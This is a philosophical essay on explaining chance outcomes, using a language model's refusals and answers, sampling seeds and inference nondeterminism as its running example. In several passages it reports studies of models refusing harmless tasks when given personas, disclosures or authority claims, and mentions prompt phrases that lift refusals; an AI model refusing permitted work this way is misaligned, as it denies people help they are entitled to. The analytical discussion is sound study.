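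A better suggestion is that Y depends on X if the *chance* of Y would have been different without X. The weather in Shanghai and the day of the week fail this test, while the wording of the prompt and the safety training pass it. Woodward makes two objections, neither of them strong. The first is that the test shows what the chance of Y depends on, not what Y depends on. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, since Salmon thought that we explain a chance event by citing what changes its chance. The second is a counterexample in which a coin lies heads up on a table and nobody has tossed it. Its chance of being heads up would have been different if someone had tossed it, yet Woodward denies that its being heads up depends on nobody having tossed it. Many people would disagree, because "nobody has touched it" is a natural explanation of why a coin is still heads up.

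### Why Jones fell ill and Smith did not

Paresis, a brain disease, develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and only in about a quarter of them. Suppose a patient, Jones, had untreated syphilis and developed paresis. The syphilis seems to explain the paresis even though it made paresis only about 25% likely. The example comes from the philosopher Michael Scriven, and Salmon, Strevens and Clatterbuck all treat it as a statistical explanation.

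Woodward agrees that the syphilis explains the paresis, but his reason is that Jones would not have developed paresis if he had not had untreated syphilis. The figure of 0.25 adds nothing to this explanation, because a doctor who knew that syphilis was the only cause of paresis could give it without knowing how often syphilis leads to paresis. The explanation would also hold if the step from syphilis to paresis were irreducibly random. So Woodward can reject statistical explanation and still allow that some chance events have explanations.

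Smith also had untreated syphilis but never developed paresis. The syphilis does not explain why, because Smith would not have developed paresis without it either. An elitist who counts 0.75, the probability of avoiding paresis, as high has to accept that the syphilis explains why Smith stayed free of paresis but not why Jones developed it, which is the reverse of the correct verdicts. An egalitarian has to accept that it explains both outcomes equally well. This is probably the best argument in the paper, because one can agree about Jones and Smith without first accepting any theory of explanation.

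Salmon was aware of the difficulty. He formulated Principle 1, which holds that the same type of circumstances cannot explain an outcome on one occasion and an incompatible outcome on another. He found it intuitive but rejected it, because under his own model the same setup can explain both a refusal and an answer. Woodward thinks any dependency account must keep the principle, since it is hard to see what "depends" could mean if an outcome and its opposite both depended on the same fact.

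A referee proposed a counterexample. Only people who have had disease X can catch disease Y, but X sometimes causes Y directly and sometimes gives immunity to it. X therefore seems able to explain both catching Y and not catching it. Woodward answers that X affects Y by two routes and that we should examine each separately. If we hold immunity fixed at "none" and vary whether the person has X, X explains only the presence of Y. A phrase such as "I am a nurse" might also affect a language model by two routes, making a request look more legitimate and drawing attention to the drugs it mentions.

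Woodward's condition may have more trouble with a simpler case, in which someone sends the running example's prompt twice and gets a refusal the first time and an answer the second. If nobody had sent the prompt, there would have been no refusal and no answer. By Woodward's condition, sending the prompt therefore seems to explain both outcomes, contrary to Principle 1. The paresis case avoids this problem because people without syphilis also escape paresis. Woodward could reply that the question is only whether the text was a refusal, given that the model wrote something. This reply is reasonable, but it requires a rule about which alternatives to consider, and the condition by itself does not provide one.

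### When the outcome might have happened anyway

Woodward then changes the example by supposing that paresis has a second possible cause. This cause is present in Jones and gives him a 0.1 probability of developing paresis without syphilis. With syphilis, the probability is 0.35. If Jones develops paresis, we can no longer say that he would have escaped it without syphilis, so Woodward concludes that we can't say the syphilis explains his illness. Either the syphilis or the other factor may have caused it. Woodward also rejects the compromise that both did.

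Woodward's wording is ambiguous here. He calls the statement "without syphilis, no paresis" false because we cannot exclude the possibility of paresis without syphilis. But being unable to exclude that possibility is a matter of ignorance, so the statement could still be true.

Lewis had argued against this kind of reasoning decades earlier. In his view, a factor causes an outcome if the outcome's chance would have been many times smaller without it, however small the chance was with it. If someone connects a bomb to a randomiser set to a low chance of detonation and the bomb goes off, that person caused the explosion. Lewis imagines an opponent discussing an event that has an 88% chance with some factor and a 3% chance without it. The opponent says that the factor probably caused the event, but that this may be one of the 3% of cases in which it would have happened anyway. Lewis replies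 that if the process is truly random, there is no hidden fact about whether the event would have happened anyway. Nothing in the past, the laws of nature or the chances determines whether it would have.

Lewis's reason for extending causation to chance events also raises a problem for Woodward. If the world is chancy, most things that happen had some chance of not happening, yet people still make ordinary causal claims about them. An account that makes most of those claims mistaken is hard to believe. Suppose doctors discovered that one person in ten million develops paresis without ever having had syphilis. If this defeated the statement about Jones, syphilis would no longer explain his paresis. If it did not, Woodward would have to say how small the remaining chance must be. Philosophers dispute whether "would" statements are true when their consequences are very probable but not certain.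 In *Chances, Counterfactuals, and Similarity*, Williams (2007) finds the objections to Lewis's original theory of such statements strong enough to require a revised version.

Lewis concedes that the opponent is right about "counterfeit" chance, where details too small to discover determine the outcome. A seeded sampler has chances of this kind. Woodward's caution about the second cause may therefore apply better to language models than to atoms.

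### When a phrase in the prompt explains a missing refusal

Suppose the prompt in the running example contains the phrase "I am a doctor", and the model always refuses the same prompt without it. With the phrase, the model refuses in 90% of samples. On Woodward's account, the phrase explains each non-refusal, because the model would have refused without it. The phrase does not explain any of the refusals, just as syphilis does not explain why Smith did not develop paresis. Hempel's rule gives the opposite result, because it depends only on which outcome was probable.

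If the model fails to refuse in 10% of samples without the phrase, a given non-refusal might have occurred anyway, so the inference fails even if the phrase raises the rate to 35%. Comparing the two rates can put bounds on the probability that the phrase was necessary, but it can't establish whether the phrase was necessary for a particular non-refusal. The table compares Woodward's strict condition with Lewis's account for four pairs of invented rates.

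| Non-refusals without the phrase | Non-refusals with the phrase | Woodward: does the phrase explain a non-refusal? | Lewis: did the phrase cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | Yes | Yes |
| 1% | 10% | Not established | Yes |
| 10% | 35% | Not established | Unclear, since the increase may be too small |
| 10% | 10% | No | No |

Studies of real models show similar contrasts, though the effect is refusal. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave 16 open models harmless classification tasks, with and without an instruction to adopt a persona such as a Black or Muslim person. When asked to rate how offensive a text was, Qwen1.5-32B refused 17% of the time with a persona and never without one. Llama2-13B refused 87% of the time with a persona and 75% without. On Woodward's account, the persona explains Qwen's refusals but not, in general, Llama2's,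 although Llama2 refused far more often. The models are old, and the figures are shares of many texts at temperature 0 rather than of repeated samples. At that temperature, an investigator could check whether the persona made the difference to a particular refusal by running the same text again without it.

Gemma2-9B refused 13.18% of the time with a persona and 0.03% of the time without one. On a strict reading, the persona doesn't explain a refusal, because the refusal might have happened anyway. But it would be odd to accept the explanation for Qwen1.5-32B and reject it for Gemma2-9B because of a refusal rate of three in 10,000 without a persona.

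Newer models also vary in how often they refuse without the added text. According to *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of harmless tasks with no information about the user, 38.1% with a biography and 46.0% with a biography that disclosed a mental health condition. Any one refusal after the disclosure might easily have occurred without it. Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the harmless tasks without user information, so a refusal after a disclosure would be much easier to attribute to the added text.

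A phrase can also have the opposite effect from the one expected. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026) reports that Llama, Gemma and Apertus models refused more often when a request began with a polite claim of institutional authority. For Gemma and Apertus, this claim produced more refusals than an explicit attempt to override the models' safety training. An investigator who found such a phrase in a prompt that the model had answered might cite it as the reason for the answer, even though it had made an answer less likely.

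It is also hard to establish that a model always refuses. Even 20 refusals in a row, the most that Larsen could have observed for one prompt and model, are compatible with a non-refusal rate of up to about 14% at 95% confidence. For 100 refusals the limit is about 3%, and for 1,000 it is about 0.3%. The true rate is never exactly zero unless truncation removes every token sequence that leads to an answer, because the softmax function gives every token a probability above zero. Anyone who applies Woodward's condition to language models therefore has to tolerate a small chance of non-refusal.

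If the prompt contains no such phrase, or every sample contains the same one and removing it makes no difference, nothing in the prompt can be cited to explain the non-refusal. Training, wording and temperature may all help explain why the refusal rate is 0.90, but in Woodward's view they don't explain why this single output was not a refusal.

### Whether the probability might explain in another way

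A defender of statistical explanation could accept all this and say that dependence is only one kind of explanation. Woodward replies that the alternatives face well-known counterexamples. If only people with syphilis get paresis, we can be certain from Jones's paresis that he has syphilis, but the paresis doesn't explain why he has it. A man who takes birth control pills can be sure he won't become pregnant, but the pills aren't the reason. These cases count against Hempel, who tied explanation to expectation. They count less against Railton, who required a mechanism, because there is no mechanism by which paresis produces syphilis or the pills keep a man from becoming pregnant.

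Woodward's other reply is that if science aims at explanations, it needs a standard that gives consistent verdicts, which several conflicting standards would not do. He grants that wanting a single standard does not show that there is one. The reply gives pluralists a reason to say when each kind of explanation applies, but it doesn't refute them.

Woodward also argues that nobody needs statistical explanations of single outcomes. Two investigators might agree that the refusal rate is 0.90 and agree about what it depends on. If one of them, an egalitarian, adds that the rate also explains each output, this gives them no reason to prefer a different theory of the model, so Woodward calls the addition an "idle wheel". Elitism does affect how one rates theories, but in an odd way. If quantum mechanics correctly gives a particle a 0.5 chance of crossing one barrier and a 0.8 chance of crossing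 another, an elitist has to say that the theory explains more in the second case, although it is equally accurate in both. The argument shows that science can manage without the claim that probabilities explain single outcomes, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

Woodward's claim that single chance outcomes have no statistical explanation is hardest to accept when the outcome was almost certain. He accepts that an ice cube's overwhelmingly high probability of melting in warm water does not explain why it melts. Statistical mechanics explains why that probability is so high, and he sees no need for any further explanation. Being told that such cubes nearly always melt would only make him wonder why they do. Someone who asks why a model refused a request might be equally dissatisfied to hear that it nearly always refuses such requests.

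Woodward raises the objection that there may be two levels of explanation, with the high probability explaining the melting and physics explaining the high probability. The probability could then explain the melting even though it does not explain itself. He says that he lacks the space to answer fully, and adds only that this picture does not fit scientific practice. This is the weakest reply in the paper, because many of his opponents accept the two-level picture. He could say instead that the warm water explains the melting, since the cube would have stayed frozen in a freezer. But statistical mechanics presumably allows a minute chance of melting even there, so he would again have to say how small a chance he can ignore.

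Woodward also denies that a refusal rate of 0.90 explains why about 90 of the 100 samples were refusals. The rate implies only that some proportions are more probable than others. For example, there is a 94% chance that between 85 and 95 of the samples will be refusals. If a probability of 0.94 could explain a fact about 100 samples, there would be no good reason to deny that it could explain a single refusal. It is also unclear which range to choose, since every refusal rate makes some range of results highly probable.

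This is a good argument against anyone who wants to explain proportions but not single outcomes. It has little force against Strevens or Salmon, who think that both have explanations. It also commits Woodward to the surprising conclusion that the refusal rate doesn't explain why most of the 100 samples were refusals, even though any other result was practically impossible.

### How a partial explanation would differ

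Hicks and Wilson's mediator view avoids several of these difficulties, although they agree with Woodward that objective explanations need real dependence in the world. In the ice cube case, the warm water partially explains the melting, and the high probability explains the connection between the two. The view therefore gives both the water and the probability a role without claiming that a cube melts because such cubes usually do. Hicks and Wilson treat proportions similarly, counting a whole series of trials as one complex setup. Drawing 100 samples from the same model with the same prompt would then partially explain why about 90 were refusals.

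Hicks and Wilson's view also gives a more natural result when a phrase raises the rate of non-refusals from 10% to 35%. On a theory where causes raise the chances of their effects, the phrase partially explains a non-refusal even though one might have occurred without it. Hicks and Wilson leave open how to measure the degree of explanation. The measure might be the 35% chance or the increase of 25 percentage points.

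The disadvantage is that they have to give up Principle 1 in some cases, such as that of the bohrium atom. They need not say that syphilis partially explains Smith's escape, because they allow for theories on which the setup includes only what raised the chance of the outcome. But on such a theory, they can no longer explain some improbable outcomes. A setup that made survival less likely could not explain the survival merely by leaving it possible.

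## Asking why the model answered rather than refused

Hicks and Wilson treat "why did the atom survive?" and "why did the atom survive rather than decay?" as different questions. The first is a plain question, and the second is a contrastive question, which has the form "why this rather than that?" Philosophers call the alternative, here decay, the foil.

Suppose the sample under investigation is number 37 of the 100, and it is a full answer. "Why did sample 37 not refuse?" looks like a plain question, but someone who asks it may want to know any of these things:

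- why sample 37 was an answer rather than a refusal
- why sample 37 was an answer when sample 12, drawn from the same prompt, was a refusal
- why the model answered this prompt when it refused a similar one
- why sample 37 was a full answer rather than a partial one.

Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, distinguishes contrasts within one case from comparisons of two cases. Asking why sample 37 was an answer rather than a refusal is a contrast within one case, since a single sample can't be both. Asking why sample 37 was an answer when sample 12 was a refusal compares two cases, and both could have been refusals. On Gijsbers's view, a comparison requires two explanations that use the same generalisation. Here, one would explain why 37 was an answer rather than a refusal, and the other why 12 was a refusal rather than an answer, so bringing in sample 12 does not avoid the original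 question about sample 37.

### Lewis on the history of a chance event

Lewis's *Causal Explanation* says that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. The history of a car crash includes the icy road, the bald tyre, the drunk driver and the causes of each of these. Any of this information can answer the question of why the crash happened. Adding "rather than" to a question narrows the request to information that would not also have been true of the history of the foil, the alternative that didn't happen. Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University invited him. He also went because he likes places with good friends and good philosophy, but that doesn't answer the contrastive question, since it would also have been a cause of his going to Oxford if he had gone there.

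Lewis uses the distinction to reconcile two beliefs that seem to conflict. People explain chance events all the time, yet it seems essential to chance that one outcome occurs rather than another for no reason. According to Lewis, the plain question has an answer because a chance event has a causal history. But the contrastive question has no positive answer, because the other outcome would have had exactly the same history. This is true whatever the probabilities are, so Lewis would say that nothing explains why sample 12 was a refusal rather than an answer, even though refusals had a probability of 0.90.

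The plain question about sample 37 has a long answer, which includes the model's training, the prompt and the temperature. Lewis also counts negative information as part of an answer. If a CIA agent was present when a dignitary dropped dead, being told it was "just coincidence" is informative because it rules out a plot. Similarly, someone who suspects that a user tampered with the prompt learns something from hearing that all 100 prompts were identical.

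Lewis's claim about identical histories needs care when the outcome is a text, because the model produces a text through many draws. In the invented example with two possible first tokens, about 91% of the non-refusals began with "Here", compared with about 3% of the refusals. "Because it began with 'Here'" is therefore a reasonable explanation of why a sample was an answer rather than a refusal. But Lewis's point then applies to the first token, since everything that led up to "Here", apart from the random number, would also have led up to "I'm".

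Percival (1999), in *The Explanation of Chance Events*, argues that the distinction does not remove the conflict. A chance event can have a substantial explanation and still, in a sense, happen for no reason if its chance was already fixed at some earlier time. Just before the first draw, the chance that sample 37 would not be a refusal was fixed at 0.10. Lewis could reply that "for no reason" just means "for no reason rather than the alternative". But Percival's condition does not mention an alternative, and someone might understandably find the plain answer unsatisfying, because every fact about the training, prompt and temperature would also have been true if sample 37 had been a refusal.

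### Hitchcock's case against the compromise

Salmon took a position like Lewis's. Suppose an urn holds one green ball for every four red ones, and someone draws a green ball. Salmon thought the contents of the urn explain why the ball was green, but not why it was green rather than red. Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, calls this kind of compromise untenable. He argues that if chance events have explanations at all, some of those explanations must be contrastive.

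1. A factor can help to explain an outcome without making it certain. It does so by being relevant, which means that the outcome's probability is different with the factor than without it.
2. Someone who asks "why E rather than A?" takes it for granted that either E or A occurred. A factor X is relevant to this question if it still affects the probability of E once we assume that much:

   P(E | X and (E or A)) ≠ P(E | E or A)

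3. A factor can meet this condition while leaving both E and A possible.
4. So anyone who accepts explanations of chance outcomes should also accept explanations of why one chance outcome occurred rather than another.

For example, suppose that opening a prompt with "I am a doctor" raises the rate of full answers from 0.7% to 7% and the rate of partial answers from 0.3% to 3%. The phrase is then relevant to why a sample was an answer rather than a refusal. But 70% of answers are full with or without the phrase, so it is irrelevant to why a sample was a full answer rather than a partial one. An instruction to give every step might be relevant to this second contrast if it changed the 70%.

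Lewis would object that the phrase was in the prompt whether the model answered or refused. According to Elzein (2018), in *The demand for contrastive explanations*, Hitchcock replies that the same events can play different causal roles depending on the outcome. The phrase is one of the causes of an answer, but if the model refused, the phrase was present and made the refusal less likely. Lewis's own definitions seem to support Hitchcock. Lewis limits an event's causal history to the event itself and what it depends on, directly or through a chain of causes. A refusal that the phrase made less likely does not, in general, depend on the phrase, so the phrase belongs to the causal history of an answer but usually not to that of a refusal.

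The argument is weaker where it moves from relevance to explanation. Sober, in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, points out that Hitchcock's condition is symmetrical. If a factor changes the probability of E, given that either E or A occurred, it also changes the probability of A. So if the doctor phrase is relevant to why one sample was an answer rather than a refusal, it is also relevant to why another was a refusal rather than an answer. Sober thinks that a factor must favour the actual outcome over the foil to explain the contrast. For example, suppose someone tosses a fair coin instead of one biased towards tails, and it lands heads. Using the fair coin made heads more likely, but it doesn't explain why the coin landed heads rather than tails.

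This objection is weak if it comes from Salmon or Railton, who already accept that a factor can explain an outcome it made less likely and have no obvious reason to be stricter about contrasts. Hitchcock's argument therefore works well against them, but not against someone like Sober, who thinks contrastive questions have their own, stricter standard.

One can also accept Hitchcock's link between the two kinds of explanation and draw the opposite conclusion. *Indeterministic Explanation* (2002), a doctoral dissertation, discusses the condition that nothing explains an outcome unless it explains why that outcome occurred rather than its opposite. On a strict reading, this condition rules out explanations of chance outcomes. The dissertation argues that the case for such explanations is too weak to justify how widely they are accepted.

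### Lipton's two patients

Lipton's *Making a Difference* starts with comparisons of two separate cases. His patients are also called Smith and Jones, but here Smith developed paresis, and only Smith had untreated syphilis. Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones developed paresis, although most people with syphilis never do. Lipton's difference condition requires the explanation to cite a cause of Smith's paresis and the absence of any corresponding event in Jones's history. If Jones had also had syphilis, Smith's syphilis would not have explained why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis.

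Lipton thinks Lewis's test is too lenient in that second case. Smith's syphilis caused Smith's paresis and could never have caused Jones's, so it passes the test even if both men had syphilis. Similarly, sample 37's copy of the prompt had no effect on sample 12, so it would pass Lewis's test as an explanation of why only sample 37 was an answer. That explanation is clearly wrong when both samples had the same prompt, and the difference condition rules it out.

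The condition is harder to apply when there is only one case. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but there is no second thermometer to compare it with. Likewise, the question of why sample 37 was an answer rather than a refusal concerns only one sample. Lipton suggests that a second case often stands in for a different version of the first. We want to know what would have been different about Smith if Smith had stayed well, but we can't observe that, so we compare Smith with Jones.

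The question "what would have been different?" is too vague to answer by itself, because Smith could have stayed well in many ways. Choosing a foil narrows the question by holding fixed whatever the two cases share. If the foil is a refusal that differs from sample 37 from the first token, any difference in the text might matter. But if the refusal has the same first 50 tokens as sample 37, those tokens can't be what made the difference.

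Elzein notes that Lipton's condition also blocks Hitchcock's reply to Lewis. The doctor phrase was a cause of the answer, but the safety training was also present and would have played the corresponding role in a refusal. Hitchcock responds that what counts as a corresponding event depends on what the questioner already knows. This seems right for everyday explanations. Someone who has never seen the prompt learns a lot from being told about the phrase, while someone who has read the prompt learns nothing from it if they also know the refusal rates with and without the phrase.

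### Which contrasts a probability can explain

Sober agrees with Salmon and Jeffrey that an improbable outcome can be explained, but sets a stricter condition for explaining why one outcome, E, occurred rather than another, A. The explanation, X, must describe causes of E that are also causes of A's absence, and E must be more probable than A given X.

Suppose someone draws a ball 1,000 times from the urn that is 20% green, replacing it each time, and gets 205 green balls and 795 red ones. On Sober's account, the contents of the urn explain why each of the 795 was red rather than green, but not why any of the 205 was green rather than red. Likewise, the refusal rate of 0.90 and the setup behind it explain why each of the 90 refusals was a refusal rather than an answer, but not why any of the ten non-refusals lacked a refusal. Hempel's demand for a high probability, which Sober takes to mean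 one above one half, gives a similar result for plain questions. The two conditions differ when there are more than two outcomes, because Sober's only requires the outcome being explained to be more probable than the particular foil.

With the doctor phrase, 90% of outputs were refusals, 7% were full answers and 3% were partial answers. If the sample is a refusal, the setup explains both contrasts, why it was not a full answer and why it was not a partial answer. If it is a full answer, the setup explains why it was not a partial answer but not why it was not a refusal. If it is a partial answer, the setup explains neither contrast. A true deterministic theory would explain both contrasts in every case, because it would give the actual outcome a probability of 1 and the others 0. Sober's main conclusion is that a true probabilistic theory never explains more of these contrasts than a true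 deterministic one, and often explains fewer.

Sober does not conclude that the deterministic theory is better in every way. For the urn, the deterministic theory might consist of 1,000 physical accounts, one for each draw, whereas the probabilistic theory covers all the draws with one simple fact. For the language model, the deterministic theory would include a separate sequence of random numbers for each of the 100 samples.

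Sober's account has an awkward consequence when an outcome can take many forms. Suppose the refusals come in 30 standard wordings, each with a probability of 3%, and a full answer has a probability of 7%. As far as the probabilities go, the setup could explain why sample 37 was a full answer rather than a refusal in any given wording, but it could not explain why the sample was a full answer rather than a refusal, because refusals have a total probability of 90%.

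Sober denies that syphilis explains why a patient developed paresis rather than stayed well, because staying well was more probable even with syphilis. Gijsbers disagrees and considers it a good explanation. Woodward's dependency condition also seems to support it, since the patient would have stayed well without syphilis. If the model always refused without the doctor phrase and answered 10% of the time with it, "because of the phrase" would be a natural reply to "why did it answer rather than refuse?". Sober's condition seems too strict because it rules out this reply.

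### Which of the questions have answers

| Question | Possible answer | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Why was sample 37 an answer? | Its causal history, including the training, prompt and settings | Records of the run, and tests of whether each factor affects the refusal rate |
| Why did the model answer this prompt when it refused a similar one? | A difference in wording | Many samples of both prompts, and of versions that differ by one phrase |
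| Why was sample 37 a full answer rather than a partial one? | A feature of the prompt that favours full answers, such as a request for every step | The proportion of full answers among the non-refusals, with and without that feature |
| Why was sample 37 an answer rather than a refusal? | Disputed: nothing (Lewis), or a factor that changed the chance of an answer (Hitchcock) | Refusal rates with and without the factor, though these would not settle the dispute |
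| Why was sample 37 an answer when sample 12 was a refusal? | Different random numbers, and different text from some token onwards | Proof that the prompts and settings were the same, the recorded random numbers, and the point where the texts diverge |

A question that compares two prompts can have a full answer. Claude Opus 4.1 refused a request through the website but not through the programming interface, and some difference between the two must explain this, even though outsiders can't identify it. The answer can also be good when only one of the refusal rates is extreme. Claude Fable 5.1 refused many requests with spaced-out digits but none with compact ones, so the spacing explains why it refused one request but not the same request with compact digits, just as syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones fell ill.

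When neither refusal rate is near 0% or 100%, a single pair of samples can be misleading. If the model refuses one prompt 90% of the time and another 60% of the time, then in 6% of pairs it will answer the first and refuse the second. The difference in wording makes that result less likely, so it would be a mistake to cite the wording as the explanation.

The same kind of test can address the question about full and partial answers, but it takes more work. At a refusal rate of 0.90, an investigator needs about 1,000 samples to collect 100 non-refusals, and the judge must reliably distinguish full answers from partial ones.

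For the disputed question, Lewis and Hitchcock would recommend the same experiments to test whether the doctor phrase changes the refusal rate. They would disagree only about whether the result answers a "rather than" question. It is probably clearest to report that the phrase raised the chance of an answer from 1% to 10%, without saying that it explains why the model answered rather than refused.

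Experiments on the prompt cannot explain why the model answered in sample 37 but refused in sample 12. Both samples had the same prompt, weights and settings. Unless the runs differed in some unnoticed way, only the random numbers and the resulting text were different.

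## Whether the random numbers explain the outcome

A deterministic algorithm produces the random numbers from the seed, so they are not strictly random. Anyone who had the seed, the model, the prompt and the settings could have worked out every token of sample 37 in advance. If the seed determined that sample 37 would be an answer, there seems to be an explanation, and the investigator only needs to look it up.

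Hydari and Iqbal explain why adding the seed is enough to determine the output. If two copies of a model have the same weights, prompt and sampling program, and their random number generators start in the same state, both copies compute the same probabilities for the first token and draw the same number, so they choose the same token. The texts still match and both generators have advanced one step, so the second tokens match too, and so on to the end. In Hicks and Wilson's terms, adding the seed turns a partial explanation into a full one, because the explanation then guarantees the outcome.

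### Gijsbers on events that something determined

Gijsbers holds that an explanation must cite what determined the outcome, and so agrees with Woodward that nobody can explain an atom's decay and regards "by chance" as an admission of defeat. But many statistical explanations concern events that something did determine, although nobody knows exactly what. Gijsbers treats these as deductions with one vague premise. If something determined that Jones would develop paresis, the explanation is as follows.

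1. Jones had untreated syphilis.
2. There is some condition H such that anyone with untreated syphilis and H develops paresis, and Jones had H.
3. So Jones developed paresis.

This argument involves no probabilities. If H turned out to be smoking, the number of other syphilis patients who smoke would affect how common paresis is among them, but not why Jones fell ill. Gijsbers concludes that, for determined events, an improbable outcome can have as good an explanation as a probable one. The opposite outcome would also have a different explanation, namely that H was absent, so the account passes Mellor's test.

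In the running example, H is a condition on the random numbers that held for the ten non-refusals and failed for the 90 refusals. How much H explains depends on how precisely we can describe it. Gijsbers accepts that "something determined it" gives no understanding. "The random numbers were of the kind that leads to an answer" is hardly better. It is like saying that a die landed on six because it left the hand in a way that leads to a six, and Gijsbers and Strevens agree that such statements explain nothing. Medical researchers can't yet describe H for Jones, but an investigator with a complete log of a language model's sampling can replace H with the actual list of random numbers.

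Gijsbers and Strevens disagree about whether that kind of detail improves an explanation. Strevens thinks a probabilistic explanation is often better even when a deterministic one is available. In an example Gijsbers takes from Strevens, a guest leaving a party goes back to thank the host and, because of the delay, later collides with a unicyclist. Strevens would include the thanks in the explanation if such an accident was unlikely, but would leave them out if the guest was drunk, the weather was terrible and a unicyclists' convention was in town, because the accident was then probable anyway. Gijsbers replies that going back made the difference in both cases, and that someone who knew the guest had first left at one of the few safe moments would want to know that the guest went back.

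Their disagreement matters less for sample 37 than for the 90 refusals. An answer had a probability of only 0.10, so Strevens's reasoning seems to allow the random numbers to be part of the explanation. The two would disagree about the refusals, which Strevens would probably explain by the refusal rate alone.

Gijsbers seems right that the random numbers made a difference in every sample, but also explains why few people would want to hear about them. After a drought in 1976, the average beak size of the finches on one Galápagos island increased. Biologists explain this by saying that large-beaked birds were better at cracking the remaining nuts, not by describing what happened to each bird. Gijsbers thinks the full story of the birds would explain that increase better, but that biologists want explanations that also apply to other droughts. Most people who test language models similarly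 want to know about more than one output.

### What the seed does and does not explain

In the invented example with two possible first tokens, a first draw of 0.89 selected "Here", and a draw of 0.87 would have selected "I'm". The opening therefore depended on the draw in the sense Woodward requires. But it also depended on the boundary between the two tokens' ranges, at 0.88. If the model had given "I'm" a probability of 0.90, the same draw of 0.89 would have selected "I'm" and begun a refusal.

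The model and the prompt determine the boundary, but the generator that produces the draw runs independently of both. The same seed would produce 0.89 whatever the user had asked. Neighbouring seeds produce unrelated draws, so knowing that seed 4,127 led to an answer doesn't help predict what seed 4,128 would do. The share of seeds that lead to a non-refusal, about 10%, is simply the non-refusal rate.

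In the invented example, most seeds that lead to non-refusals give a first draw above 0.88. This only restates where the boundary is, and the boundary's position depends on how someone wrote the sampling program. If the program listed "Here" first, draws below 0.12 would select it and a different set of seeds would lead to answers, even though the model's behaviour would be exactly the same.

If nothing else differed, the seed explains why sample 37 differed from sample 12, but it provides no information about the model. The seed is mainly useful for replaying outputs. Hydari and Iqbal recommend seeded runs for investigating incidents because an investigator who can replay an output can then change one thing at a time.

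### Why the same seed may not reproduce the output

Even with a fixed seed, the boundaries can move slightly between runs because rounding depends on the order of addition. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 as 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) as 0.1.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that the order of arithmetic operations varies mainly because the number of requests a server processes together changes from moment to moment, not because parallel processors finish at unpredictable times, as a common theory held. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests normally computes exactly the same numbers, but a user's output can depend on how busy the server is.

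The company asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". These runs had no sampling noise, so the difference came from the arithmetic. If Gijsbers is right that everything that makes a difference to an outcome helps explain it, then other people's requests to the server help explain why eight texts left out Queens.

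Thinking Machines Lab also wrote replacement routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. With these, all 1,000 texts were identical. The routines were slower, and a test workload on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, built on the same routines. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes an alternative called LLM-42, which generates tokens, checks them and goes back if the check fails. It checks only requests that need to be reproducible, so other users lose little speed.

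These methods do not remove every source of variation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that changing the number or type of processors can change the output. The effect is larger for models that write a long chain of thought, because a small early difference can grow. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that a company may replace the model without changing its name. OpenAI has offered a seed setting with a "system fingerprint", a code that helps users notice such changes.

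Most of this work concerns temperature 0. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) examines token probabilities, because small changes in them can also affect sampled text. With a fixed seed, a small shift in the boundary between two tokens' probability ranges changes which token is chosen only if the random draw falls between the old boundary and the new one. This is very unlikely for any single token, but a long output contains thousands, and changing one can be enough to change the outcome.

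### Changing the prompt and keeping the noise

If the investigator can replay sample 37 exactly, it seems possible to ask what that sample would have been with a different prompt, by changing the prompt and reusing the same random numbers. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, distinguish this from the usual experiment, in which researchers change something and draw new samples to see how the change affects the model's outputs in general. Reusing the random numbers is meant to show how the change would have affected one particular output.

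Suppose a model refuses with probability 0.6 and answers with probability 0.4, and a change to the prompt makes these 0.3 and 0.7. For simplicity, suppose also that a single random draw decides between the two. If the original sample was an answer, whether it would still have been an answer with the new prompt depends on how the sampler uses its random numbers.

One sampler always puts "refuse" first, while another puts the more likely option first, which is a natural design because top-p truncation already sorts the tokens by probability.

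| | "Refuse" always first | Likelier option first |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Refuse 0 to 0.6, answer 0.6 to 1 | Refuse 0 to 0.6, answer 0.6 to 1 |
| New prompt | Refuse 0 to 0.3, answer 0.3 to 1 | Answer 0 to 0.7, refuse 0.7 to 1 |
| Draws that led to the original answer | 0.6 to 1 | 0.6 to 1 |
| Result of the same draws with the new prompt | Always an answer | An answer below 0.7, a refusal above |
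| Probability that the sample would have been a refusal | 0 | 0.75 |

Both samplers produce refusals 60% of the time with the first prompt and 30% of the time with the second, so ordinary sampling cannot distinguish them, however many samples are drawn. But they imply very different outcomes for this sample if the prompt had been changed. With the second sampler, switching to the second prompt would probably have turned this answer into a refusal, even though the switch makes answers more likely overall.

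Michael Oberst and David Sontag made this argument in 2019 about decision processes in which chance affects what happens next. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) applies it to text. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when more than one value of it fits the available data. Here the data include the observed outputs and the results of every possible experiment on the prompt.

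A language model differs from a patient in that someone wrote its sampler and can read the code, so there is a correct answer to what a particular program would have done with the same random numbers. But the answer is odd because it can depend on how the programmers sorted the tokens. If two companies offered the same model with identical refusal rates but sorted the tokens differently, a certain phrase might have been necessary for a sample's outcome at one company but not at the other.

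### The Gumbel-max sampler

Researchers who want a single answer usually adopt a particular sampler, the Gumbel-max construction. Instead of one draw per token position, it uses a separate random number for every token in the vocabulary and chooses

token = the t with the largest value of log p(t) + g(t)

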